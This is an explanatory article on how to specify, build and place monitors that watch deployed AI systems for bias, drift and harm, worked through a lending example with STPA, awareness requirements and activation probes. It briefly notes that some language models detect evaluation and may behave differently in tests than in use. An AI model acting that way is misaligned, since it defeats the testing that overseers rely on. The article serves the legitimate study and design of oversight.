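# AI systems that monitor their own risks, biases and harms: how to specify, build, test and manage them

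## What it means for an AI system to monitor itself

An AI system monitors itself when part of it observes how the system behaves in use, and raises an alarm or changes that behaviour when something goes wrong. The problem may be an attack, unequal treatment of groups of people, harm to society, a gap in the records or a breach of an ethical rule. Engineers have long monitored deployed software for crashes and slow responses, but monitoring it for bias and harm is newer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, found wide agreement that this work is needed but few settled methods for doing it.

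For example, a lender might use a model to approve or decline loan applications. Before launch, staff test it on two groups, A and B. The model approves 65% of applicants with a long credit history and 30% of those with a short one, whichever group they come from. Long histories are held by 90% of A applicants and 80% of B applicants, so the approval rates are 61.5% for A and 58% for B. The difference between these rates, the approval gap, is 3.5 percentage points. The model passes because the lender's limit is 10 points.

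A year later the lender has opened in a new region, and only half of its B applicants have long histories. The same model now approves 47.5% of group B, and the gap is 14 points. Nobody notices, because the dashboard tracks accuracy. If the model is right 80% of the time for both kinds of applicant, it is right 80% of the time whatever the mix. (Whether a 14-point gap is unfair when one rule applies to everybody is open to argument. But the lender set a limit and has broken it without knowing.)

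These figures are illustrative, but *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gives a similar example for credit models. A model passes its launch audit, and six months later the regional mix of applicants has changed, but accuracy has stayed steady and there has been no alert.

The monitored system is the lender's model and the software around it. A monitor is a component that observes a running system and reports whether a stated condition holds, here that the gap stays under 10 points. Runtime is the period when the system is in use, rather than being designed or tested. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the correct outputs. The lender had the first kind of drift, because the mix of people applying changed. It would have had the second kind if a large local employer had closed and, as a result, people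 with good records had begun to default.

### Why a test before release does not settle the matter

A pre-release test measures a model against one population at one time. The lender's test was correct, but it stopped being informative when the population changed.

How much a given change matters depends on the measure. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when the rate of some outcome changes within groups, certain fairness criteria hold exactly for an unchanged model while others can drift. Suppose the model approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. If the share of B applicants who would repay falls from 70% to 50%, and the model still approves the same share of each kind, B's approval rate falls from 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50%, but the error rates stay the same. A monitor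 on approval rates might well raise an alarm while a monitor on error rates would not, even though both are working correctly.

Drift of this sort happens in practice. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 surgical records from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Across the 1.7 million cases in the study, gaps in performance by race and sex shifted over time. Recalibrating a model when its overall performance slipped narrowed the gaps in some periods and widened them in others. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) found a clearer case in property tax assessment in Cook County, Illinois, where assessed values stay fixed between updates. In the southern suburbs, a measure of how heavily the county over-assessed cheap homes relative to expensive ones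 moved from −0.46 to −0.38, where zero means even treatment. No assessed values had changed, but prices had risen faster in the cheapest neighbourhoods. A monitor that looks only for deterioration would miss this drift towards fairness, and the model's owner might credit the model for an improvement caused by the market.

Direct evidence from lending is thinner. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates a loan system that meets the equal-approval test at launch but then goes wrong through its own decisions, as declined applicants apply elsewhere, collect credit inquiries and see their credit scores fall. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) simulates a recession, in which the approval gap by race moved only between about 1 and 3 points across test years. Some lenders may fail before drift becomes the problem. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement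 With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) alleges that the lender, Earnest, failed to test its models for unequal impact.

Language models add further difficulties. Rao and colleagues point out that a language model may respond differently to the same input, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

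### Three arrangements that share a name

People use "self-monitoring" for three quite different arrangements, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

A company can build a monitoring component into the product. According to Narla, Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a commercial example, recomputes bias measures over each scheduled window of live data and sends an alert when the confidence interval leaves an allowed range. Some components, called enforcers or shields, can also change or block a decision. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) develops "fairness shields" that sit behind a finished model and alter its decisions, at the lowest total cost, so that a fairness limit holds over a fixed period. All of these components do calculations on the model's outputs and require nothing of the model itself.

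A language model can also report on itself, for example when someone asks how confident it is or whether it broke a rule during its last task. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, proposes research on "self-accountable" agents that would flag possibly unfair actions, warn people before risky decisions and report their own part in failures. The network whose behaviour is in doubt also writes the report, so the accuracy of such reports has to be tested by experiment. The lender's scoring model could not report on itself, because its only output is a score.

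An organisation can also check its own product, for example by having compliance staff sample last quarter's decisions, compute the gap and write a memo. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do something similar under a monitoring plan that runs for the system's lifetime, though Liu notes that the Act does not specify what should trigger a review.

Strictly speaking, only the built-in component is a monitor. The lender could have any one of the three without the other two. For example, the component could raise alarms that no one reads, or a diligent compliance team could work from spreadsheets with no monitor in the product.

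### The feedback loop

Most designs for built-in self-monitoring descend from *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), an article by two IBM researchers. The article argued that computing systems were becoming too complex for human administrators to run. It proposed pairing each "managed element", such as a printer, a database or a whole application, with an "autonomic manager". The manager repeats four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute), which all use a shared store of knowledge.

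1. *Monitor.* The manager records each decision with the applicant's group, the length of credit history and the model version, and computes the approval gap. It needs to know who belongs to which group, and a lender may not hold that information.
2. *Analyse.* It asks whether the gap is real. With 400 applicants per group, a measured gap of 14 points carries a 95% margin of about 7 points either way, so the true gap could lie anywhere from 7 to 21. That excludes zero but does not show that the lender has crossed its limit of 10. With 2,000 per group the range narrows to roughly 11 to 17, and it does. Analysis also looks for a cause. Splitting the figures by credit history would show that the approval rule is unchanged and the mix of applicants is not.
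3. *Plan.* It compares responses: send declined applicants with short histories to a human reviewer, retrain on data from the new region, or suspend automatic declines. Each has a price in staff time, credit losses or delay.
4. *Execute.* It carries out the chosen response and goes back to monitoring. The return matters, given that updating the surgical models sometimes made their gaps worse.

The knowledge store holds what all four steps draw on, such as the 10-point limit, the launch figures and a record of earlier repairs.

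Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over the cycle in stages. Automated functions would first only collect information for administrators, later suggest actions, and act on lower-level decisions once people trusted them. A lender could reasonably stop at the suggestions. The analogy with IT maintenance is limited because nobody has a list of the loans that a fair lender would have made. In the article's example, where the correct output is known, an accounting system installs an upgrade, testers find faulty output in three new modules, and the system reverts to the old version within minutes.

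### A system that holds its own requirements

The loop needs a standard to compare behaviour against, and a threshold alone is a poor one. If the lender's monitor contains only the number 10, it can report that the gap is 14, but not why 10 mattered or what assumptions the limit depends on.

Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues (2010), in *Requirements-Aware Systems*, proposed that the running system should hold a model of its own requirements, in a form that both the software and its maintainers can query. Requirements usually live in documents that engineers write before the system exists. The proposal would turn them into objects in memory, with links between them: which smaller goals serve this goal, which component or person is responsible for it, what assumptions it rests on. For the lender, the entry "approval gap under 10 points" would carry the assumption "applicants resemble those in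 the launch data". When the new region opened and the assumption failed, the system could trace which requirements depended on it, before the gap itself had grown large enough to measure. (A later refinement, the awareness requirement, states how often another requirement or assumption may fail.)

Sawyer and colleagues argue for systems that hold their own requirements in environments that change in ways nobody listed in advance, where sensing a change does not tell the system what to do about it. They concede that ordinary trigger rules are enough where designers can foresee the changes. A fix for one requirement can also break another. In their example, a slow web service is replaced with a faster one that turns out to cost more or to be less secure. The lender's equivalent would be a change that narrows the gap but raises defaults. A system that holds all its requirements can at least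 detect the conflict. It can also relax a minor requirement temporarily to protect a critical one, and the same group had designed a language, RELAX, in which an engineer marks where this is allowed.

The paper describes itself as a research agenda. RELAX had no implementation that monitored anything at runtime, and the paper lists handling uncertainty and explaining the system's choices to users among its open problems. It also states that many requirements are too vague to measure directly. This problem is much worse for a requirement such as "treat people fairly" than for "respond within two seconds".

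### What a system can see from inside

The concerns people want an AI system to watch for vary considerably in how much they show up in its own data.

| Concern | Observable from inside | Not observable from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Unusual inputs, tool calls and access patterns | Attacks that resemble normal use; tampering with the monitor's own data |
| Fairness | Approval rates by group, if the system holds group data; error rates where outcomes arrive | Whether declined applicants would have repaid; people who never applied |
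| Societal impact | Volume and type of use; complaints that reach the operator | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people; effects further downstream |
| Transparency | Whether a log entry or explanation exists and is complete | Whether the explanation is faithful to the model's computation; whether its reader understood it |
| Ethical responsibility | Breaches of a written rule; missing approvals | Whether the rule is the right one; who should answer for the result |

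The list overlaps with the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an expert group drew up for the European Commission, which Cano Córdoba summarises. Those requirements also include privacy and human oversight. Several entries in the right-hand column reflect problems that practitioners raised at NIST's workshops or that Jenkins and colleagues describe, such as harm too diffuse to appear in any single incident and explanations that do not match what the system did.

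Some authors are more hopeful about the lower rows. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) treats responsibility as a control problem, much like Kephart and Chess's loop with institutions added around it. It argues that a system can continuously monitor and enforce fairness, user autonomy, cognitive burden and explanation quality. A system can certainly monitor a proxy measure for each of these, but the loop has no way to check how well the measure reflects what it stands for.

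### Whether the check should stand apart from what it checks

The main disagreement is over whether to build the monitor into the system. The argument for doing so is that an internal monitor has more access and can act sooner. A component inside the lender's system can check every application and hold a decision before the applicant receives it. New York City requires an independent bias audit of hiring algorithms once a year, and on that schedule the lender's gap could go unnoticed for most of the year. Outsiders also see less. Jenkins and colleagues observe that an AI agent's supervisor may see only the final output when the relevant event was an earlier tool call, and that the agent may act faster than any person can review.

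The opposing case comes partly from system safety, an engineering discipline developed for aircraft and other hazardous machinery. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and argues that technical choices about the model cannot make an AI system safe on their own, because safety also depends on the people and institutions around it. Accidents often happen when a controller's representation of the process is wrong, and a monitor that shares the model's representation will share its errors. Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud and a risk classification system played a part. If that system had contained a monitor that counted each accusation as a confirmed case of fraud, the monitor would presumably have shown the classifier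 working well.

Auditors also question the motives behind self-monitoring. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Courts seem to share this concern. Liu cites a settlement that requires the tenant-screening firm SafeRent to have a third party validate any new score before use, and another that requires Meta to report to an independent reviewer every four months.

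The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dobbe warns against relying *solely* on a system's internal model, but also lists the ability to observe the system's state among the conditions for controlling it, which supports having monitors. Liu objects that audits happen on a fixed schedule rather than in response to market changes, but an outside auditor could respond to those changes just as well as an inside one. A monitor can also be more or less independent, because an engineer can decide how much data and code it shares with the model it watches.

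A built-in monitor cannot independently check the assumptions it was built on. The lender's staff set the 10-point limit, defined the groups and decided to count only people who applied, and the monitor relies on all three choices. An alarm is still a good reason to act, because the lender has little motive to invent one, but a year without alarms is much weaker evidence that the lender treats people fairly.

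## Turning a feared harm into a requirement that can be checked

Engineers can't act on "the system should treat people fairly" until someone turns it into a requirement that a program can check, such as "in each calendar month, the approval rates of groups A and B differ by less than 10 points". This takes five steps.

1. *List the harms and who suffers them.* The lender turns away people in group B who would have repaid.
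2. *State the condition that must hold.* Group B gets loans about as often as group A.
3. *Choose an observable measure.* The approval gap, which needs a log of decisions and a record of each applicant's group.
4. *Set a threshold and a time window.* Under 10 points in each calendar month, with at least 2,000 applicants per group, because chance moves the figure too much in smaller samples.
5. *Name the response and its owner.* The head of credit risk checks any breach and, if it is real, sends declined applicants with short credit histories to human reviewers within five working days.

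The order of the steps matters because a team that starts at the third step, with whatever numbers it already collects, repeats what the lender did at first, when it monitored accuracy because that was on the dashboard.

### Finding the harms

Safety engineers have a method for the first two steps called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the system's control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen.

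A loss involves anything of value that a stakeholder finds it unacceptable to lose. Analysts ask each stakeholder what they value and turn the answers into losses. In lending the answers differ a good deal. The applicant wants approval, the lender wants to approve only likely repayers, and society wants no discrimination by race or gender, as *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) points out, and the usual training objective reflects only the lender's wish. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) adds a harm that approval rates hide: a lender can grant a loan at an interest rate so high that the borrower will probably default. The lender's list might read:

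- L-1: People who would repay cannot get credit.
- L-2: Borrowers take on debt that they cannot repay.
- L-3: Applicants lose control of private information.
- L-4: Applicants cannot understand or contest a decision.
- L-5: The lender loses money.

Public bodies can use the method too. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies it to a city's welfare algorithm and starts from the harm of wrongful denial of benefits.

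A hazard is a state of the system that the designers can influence and that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. In the loan system that She and colleagues simulate, the lender sets the approval threshold but cannot control how much a default lowers someone's credit score. One hazard for the lender is therefore "the lending system approves group B far less often than group A (L-1)". Inverting it gives the constraint, "the lending system must approve group B about as often as group A". Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard because it makes the definition circular, and "the system lends unfairly" has the same fault.

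The control structure shows who can act on what, and what information comes back to them. The credit-risk team controls the model, the model controls the decisions, and the dashboard is the team's feedback. Analysts then ask how each action could cause a hazard. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, turns each way of going wrong into a "shall" requirement. For the action "start human review of declines", that gives:

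- *Not done when needed:* the team shall start human review when it confirms a breach.
- *Done when harmful:* the team shall not start it while reviewers have a backlog of more than ten working days.
- *Done too late:* the team shall start it within five working days.
- *Stopped too soon:* the team shall continue it until the gap has stayed under 10 points for a full month.

The last step is to ask why the team might fail to act. Perhaps the dashboard shows only accuracy, or the team believes that applicants still resemble those in the launch data. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, found both kinds of cause, missing feedback and mistaken beliefs, when they applied STPA to a sepsis alert for premature babies, an insulin controller and image generators. They also found a cause that STPA does not usually consider: retraining, updates or wider use can outpace the safeguards,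 as when the lender moves into a new region. In the sepsis case, they noted that an alert which physicians must follow in effect controls them. By the same reasoning, a loan officer who has to follow the score cannot serve as a check on it.

There is no agreed length for the list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than seven to ten. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used a language model to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails, and got 145 losses for 20 stakeholders and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The researchers say they would not have anticipated some of them, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. Others, such as "lacks a centralized dashboard", name a missing component, which Leveson and Thomas advise against because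 it settles on a solution too early. A long list is probably most useful for drawing up a short one.

Hong and colleagues also found that nothing in the design of their first monitor ensured that an operator would look at the dashboard, or keep looking once the notifications became tiresome. The fifth step names an owner for this reason.

Neither study measured how many real harms the method misses. Rismani and colleagues relied on one lead analyst and checked the results against the literature and with experts. Hong and colleagues worked through a single example. Both studies show that people can use STPA on AI products, but not that the resulting list is complete.

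### Saying how often a requirement may fail

Most requirements fail occasionally, so the lender also has to decide how much failure it will accept. *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems* (Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues, 2011) proposed awareness requirements for this purpose, which are requirements about the success or failure of other requirements or of assumptions the design depends on. The paper's running example is an ambulance dispatch system.

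Each time the system pursues a requirement, it creates a new instance of that requirement. For example, every emergency call creates a new instance of "input emergency information". Each instance starts as *undecided* and ends as *succeeded* or *failed*. Instances of goals and tasks can also end as *cancelled*. The five types of awareness requirements set limits on these outcomes.

- *Regular:* the requirement must never fail. "Input emergency information" is one, since everything later depends on it.
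- *Aggregate:* a limit on the rate or number of failures. Searching the call database should succeed 95% of the time over one-week periods. Dispatching an ambulance should fail at most once a week. Ambulances should arrive within 10 minutes 60% of the time and within 15 minutes 80% of the time, measured daily.
- *Trend:* a limit on how the success rate changes. The monthly success rate for sending no unnecessary extra ambulances should not fall twice in a row.
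- *Delta:* a limit on a difference, usually in time. The update that an ambulance has arrived should come within 10 minutes of informing the driver. Operators should decide within 5 minutes whether a call is a duplicate, whatever they decide.
- *Meta:* a limit on another awareness requirement. The weekly 95% target for database searches should itself succeed 75% of the time over a month.

The meta type allows a graduated response. After one bad week, the system might only tag calls as possibly ambiguous, but after two bad weeks in four, someone should investigate the database. Engineers can add further levels, as long as each refers only to the level directly below it, which prevents circular definitions.

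Small details of wording affect when an alarm goes off. Souza and colleagues say the monthly target fails when two weeks in four are bad, but their published code for success rates requires a result strictly above the stated figure, so three good weeks out of four would also fail. The trend example would regularly raise false alarms, because three monthly rates that vary only by chance will come out in falling order one time in six.

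The numbers in a requirement are the hardest part to get from stakeholders. Souza and colleagues recommend starting with words, such as "a high success rate over a medium number of cases", and setting the numbers afterwards, because "high" can mean 80% for one requirement and 99.99% for another. Critical goals and regulations are good places to look for candidate requirements.

To make the requirements checkable, programmers add calls to the software that report when each instance starts, ends, succeeds, fails or is cancelled. The researchers tested their patterns on scenarios that should come out true, false or undetermined, and the monitor gave the correct result every time. Logging events usually added less than 1% to the running time. The tests did not examine whether 95% was the right target.

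Each ambulance response can be checked on its own, because the ambulance either arrives within 10 minutes or it does not. An approval gap between groups can only be measured over many loan decisions, so for fairness, the instance that passes or fails has to be the monthly check.

### Five requirements for the lender

The table gives one awareness requirement for each of the five concerns. The figures are illustrative.

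| Concern | Requirement | How often it may fail | Response beyond that, and owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Only the credit-risk team changes the model or the monitor's limits | Never (regular) | Restore the last approved version and lock the account; head of security |
| Fairness | The monthly approval gap is under 10 points | At most one month in any twelve (aggregate) | Withdraw the model in the affected region and retrain it; chief lending officer |
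| Societal impact | A new borrower misses no payment in the first six months | The quarterly success rate in a region may not fall by more than 1 point twice running (trend) | Pause loan offers there and commission a study of affordability; chief lending officer |
| Transparency | Each decline has a stored record of the inputs, the model version and the reasons given | At most 0.5% of declines each week (aggregate) | Hold decline letters until the records are complete; head of operations |
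| Ethical responsibility | A named person with power to reverse the decision rules on each appeal | Never later than five working days after the appeal (delta) | A director rules on it the next day; head of complaints |

A single month over the fairness limit still leads to human review. The awareness requirement applies when a second month exceeds the limit, which suggests that the review has not solved the problem.

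If fewer than 2,000 people from either group apply in a month, the fairness check is undecided for that month. A lender with few B applicants might therefore never fail the check, so the lender should also require that no more than two months in a row be undecided.

An assumption can have its own requirement. At launch, 80% of group B applicants had long credit histories. Suppose the lender requires this share to stay between 70% and 90%. At 70%, the model approves 54.5% of group B and the gap is 7 points, so an alarm at that point warns the lender before the gap exceeds its limit.

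Souza and Mylopoulos, in *From Awareness Requirements to Adaptive Systems*, describe several possible responses to a failure: adjust a parameter, relax the requirement, shut the function down, or compensate for the damage. They had no precise method for choosing which parameter to adjust. Compensation is easy to forget. Retraining the lender's model helps next month's applicants, but the lender also has to reopen the applications it declined while the gap was over the limit.

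### When the harm has no direct measure

The societal and ethical rows of the table do not measure what the lender fears. The societal row uses missed payments as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for hardship caused by debt. But some borrowers keep up their payments by skipping meals or borrowing elsewhere, and the lender records them as successes. The figure also leaves out the people the lender declined, who may have gone to a more expensive lender, and it is not available until at least six months after the loan.

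Engineers meet the same problem with physical sensors. *RELAX* (Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010) describes plans for a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old widow who needs to drink enough water. Her cups measure how much liquid leaves them, but Mary sometimes uses a cup to water her flowers. The design therefore adds sensors to the flowerpots, taps and sink outlets, though the paper still classes every one of these measurements as incomplete. The lender can likewise list the ways a borrower could be in trouble without missing a payment, and find a second measure for each. Credit-bureau data would cover debts to other lenders, and a yearly survey of borrowers would pick up some of the remaining cases.

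The ethical row puts a duty on people. Software can check that a named person ruled on the appeal within five days, but it cannot check that they thought about it. A reviewer who confirms every decline in ten seconds passes. The lender could watch the share of appeals that succeed, and a figure of zero over several hundred appeals would be suspicious. A target for that share would be a mistake, though, since reviewers could meet it by reversing decisions at random. A better check is for a second person to re-decide a sample of appeals without seeing the first ruling. (Which moral values should become rules at all is a separate problem.)

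### Requirements that bend

An awareness requirement allows some instances to fail, whereas RELAX, a requirements language designed by Whittle and colleagues, allows an instance to succeed only partly. The engineer starts from ordinary "shall" statements and asks whether each must always hold. If it must, it becomes an *invariant*, which nobody may loosen. Otherwise the engineer writes down what in the environment could get in the way, which sensors can observe it, and which other requirements would suffer. If the uncertainty is real, the engineer loosens the wording with a phrase such as "as close as possible to", "as early as possible" or "as many as possible".

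These phrases get their meaning from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. "Roughly two" might have degree 1 at exactly 2 and fall in a straight line to 0 at 1.5 and 2.5, so 2.25 counts as roughly two to degree 0.5. Unlike a probability, this degree measures how well a known value fits the description.

In Mary's home, the fridge plans a diet with calories "as close as possible to" the ideal and tracks "as many as possible" of the food packages. The requirement that an alarm sound when Mary has not moved for some hours is an invariant, so in an emergency the system can drop the food tracking and put its resources into the alarm. Her water intake has both a flexible requirement, to stay as close as possible to the ideal during the day, and an invariant, to reach a firm minimum by bedtime.

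Suppose the lender writes that the approval gap shall be "as close as possible to zero", with a degree of satisfaction that falls from 1 at zero to 0 at 20 points. The launch gap of 3.5 points scores 0.825 and the later gap of 14 points scores 0.3, but neither violates the requirement. A system that balances several relaxed requirements could accept 0.3 on fairness in exchange for fewer defaults and still be working as designed. "As early as possible" is weaker still. Its degree of satisfaction approaches zero over time without reaching it, so it technically permits any later time, as Whittle and colleagues acknowledge. Under that wording, the lender could answer an appeal after a year and still comply.

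Loosening a requirement is reasonable when the people who bear the shortfall also benefit, as Mary does when the system neglects her diet plan to get help faster. It is dangerous when one group bears the shortfall and somebody else benefits, as is usual with fairness. In such cases, the requirement needs a floor, like Mary's minimum by bedtime. Souza and colleagues show how to get a similar effect without fuzzy logic, by requiring 60% of ambulances to arrive within 10 minutes, 80% within 12 and all within 15. The lender could require a gap under 6 points in at least nine months of any twelve, under 10 in at least eleven, and under 15 in all twelve.

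A system can also loosen its own limits. In one of the ambulance examples, when ambulances miss the daily arrival targets, the system lowers the targets from 60% and 80% to 50% and 70%, so that staff get another message only if performance gets worse. This is a sensible way to avoid repeated messages, but at the lender the same rule would turn a 10-point limit into a 12-point limit without anyone deciding that 12 was acceptable. A limit that protects people should change only when a named person signs off on the change.

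Experimental support for relaxing requirements is limited. A follow-up project from 2011 to 2013 reduced unnecessary adaptations in adaptive systems by relaxing the claims they relied on when the evidence for those claims was uncertain, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The summary gives no figures, and a lender would also need to know how many necessary corrections the method suppressed.

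### How specifications go wrong

The simplest mistake is to copy a principle and call it a requirement. A monitor for "The system shall be fair and accountable" would never raise an alarm, because nobody has defined what counts as failure. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) cites findings that 75% of AI ethics frameworks contain only general principles with very little detail, and that more than 80% offer little or nothing on practical application. It also criticizes ethics checklists because most of their questions need only a yes or a no.

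Thresholds are often based on whatever data is available. The lender might have chosen a 10-point limit because the worst monthly gap in the previous year was 9, in which case the limit is based on past results rather than on any harm. Converting the limit into a number of people helps. With 4,000 applicants a month in group B, a 10-point gap means 400 fewer approvals than at group A's rate, and staff can debate whether that is acceptable.

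The choice of measure can go wrong in the same way. Whittle and colleagues start with the requirement and then choose sensors that can check it. They found that radio tags would miss untagged and half-eaten food, so they added cameras and weight sensors to the fridge. If the extra sensors were too expensive, they would reduce what the system may do by itself. A lender with no data on group membership can similarly collect it where the law allows, estimate it and accept the error, or stop the model from declining people automatically.

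Any measure with consequences also gives people a reason to improve the number without reducing the harm. In the month when half of the 4,000 B applicants have short histories, the lender approves 1,900 of the 4,000, or 47.5%, and the gap is 14 points. The lender then adds a web page warning people with short histories that they will probably be declined, and 1,200 of them give up. It approves 1,540 of the remaining 2,800, or 55%. The gap falls to 6.5 points, well inside the limit, but 360 fewer people in group B have loans.

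Nobody may have intended this, as the page might be an honest attempt to save people a wasted application. The lender can guard against it by tracking the number of approvals in each group, the number of people who abandon an application, and the interest rates it charges. Interest rates matter because approving people at ruinous rates also narrows the gap between groups. The lender should also not base the head of credit risk's bonus on the gap.

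### Fairness measures that conflict

The lender could have chosen a different fairness measure, but some of these measures cannot all be met at once. In the table, each group has 1,000 hypothetical applicants, of whom 700 in group A and 500 in group B would repay. The table shows the results for group B under three rules, each making group B equal to group A on one measure. Under all three, the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay.

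| | Group A | B: equal error rates | B: equal repayment among approved | B: equal approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 560 of 700 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Non-repayers approved | 60 of 300 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 43 of 500 (9%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |
| Approval rate | 62% | 50% | 44% | 62% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |

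Each rule for group B breaks at least one of the other equalities. Better engineering cannot remove the conflict, because it follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *t* the share of repayers the lender approves, *f* the share of non-repayers it approves, and *v* the share of approved applicants who repay. Then

*f* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, *f* must also differ, unless the lender approves no repayers or all its approved applicants repay. Equal approval rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. The approval rate is *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the approval rates must also differ, unless *t* equals *f*, which means the model does not distinguish repayers from non-repayers.

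The result rules out exact equality on every measure at once. Limits that allow some difference can be met together if the groups' repayment rates are close enough, and staff should check this before launch. Here the rates are too far apart. With equal error rates, the approval gap is 12 points, which exceeds the lender's limit.

The choice of measure should depend on which loss the lender ranks first. If it is L-1 (people who would repay cannot get credit), the natural measure is the share of repayers approved in each group, but the lender never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid. If it is L-2 (unpayable debt), repayment among approved applicants matters more. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) argues that accuracy deserves significant weight in credit scoring partly because it keeps borrowers from taking on more than they can repay. Approval rates make sense if staff distrust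 the repayment records, for example because earlier borrowers in group B defaulted as a result of paying higher interest. For L-5 (the lender's own money), the lender should use its own data to estimate how much profit it would give up for fairness, because *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) found that earlier research had paid little attention to this trade-off in loan approval.

The lender should record why it chose a measure and who made the decision, and keep reporting the other measures. To bring the approval gap in the table under 10 points, it would have to approve more than 520 people in group B instead of 500. Whoever signs off the limit should know that some of the extra loans will probably go to people who cannot repay them.

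## Where to put the monitor and what it may do

Once the lender has a requirement that a program can check, engineers have to decide where that program runs and what it may do when the requirement isn't met. These choices depend on each other. A monitor that only writes to a log can run almost anywhere, but one that blocks loan decisions has to receive each decision before the applicant does, and blocking one by mistake does harm.

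### Four places for a monitor

The closest place to put a monitor is inside the model. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, to produce its next word, and a small classifier called a probe can read those numbers while the model runs. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes in live services. It points out that a probe could in principle flag an answer before the model has produced the harmful part, which a classifier that reads only the text cannot do.

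Probes also cost little to run. Those in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) outperformed language-model classifiers at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, explain that using a second language model to check every step of an agent's work is often too expensive and slow. Their probe reduced the model's output rate by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, though it needed an extra graphics processor. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) timed only the copying of activations out of the model, and found no measurable delay for one request and a 0.067% delay for eight at a time. It did not measure the cost of human review or blocked actions, which may well exceed the cost of running the probe.

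The drawback is that a probe gets all its input from the model. If the model does not recognize that a request is harmful, its activations may contain nothing for the probe to find. Engineers train each probe for one model, so a new model needs a new probe. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that a probe reading the model's answers can reach a different verdict when the operator changes how the service groups requests, because the model then writes different text. A probe of this kind also scores one conversation at a time, so it cannot measure an approval gap.

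The lender's gap monitor would more naturally go in the same application as the model, as a small piece of code that reads the same database. There it can read each applicant's group, the decision and the model version, and it can hold a letter before it goes out. It costs little and adds almost no delay. But it shares the model's data, servers and passwords. Suppose a software update starts recording missing credit histories as short ones. The model then declines more people in group B, whose records are more often incomplete. The monitor splits the gap by credit history and reports that the approval rule is unchanged and the mix of applicants has shifted. That diagnosis was correct when the lender opened in a new region, but here it is wrong, and the monitor cannot detect the error because it reads the same faulty field.

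A separate service, with its own machine and its own account, keeps working when the loan software crashes. It can also catch the faulty field if it fetches credit histories directly from the credit bureau. But it is a second system to maintain, and it slightly delays every decision if it has the power to block. A check that runs alongside the decision avoids the delay but can only report afterwards. A separate service also has access to less information. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note that a monitor can detect a broken condition only if some interface exposes the relevant information. If the loan software does not pass on interest rates, the service cannot detect ruinous ones. Such gaps are common. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed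 94 sources and found none that monitored a whole production system, from the incoming data to the business that uses the output.

The last place to put the monitor is outside the organisation, with a regulator or an auditor. An outsider uses none of the lender's servers and shares fewer of its motives, but usually receives information late, and only what the organisation discloses. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her 20 feet. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her. According to Cruise's summary of a law firm's review, the company had played, or tried to play, officials a video of the dragging without mentioning the dragging aloud, and the evidence did not establish that it intended to deceive them. Information also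 got lost inside the company. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the contractors who assisted the cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

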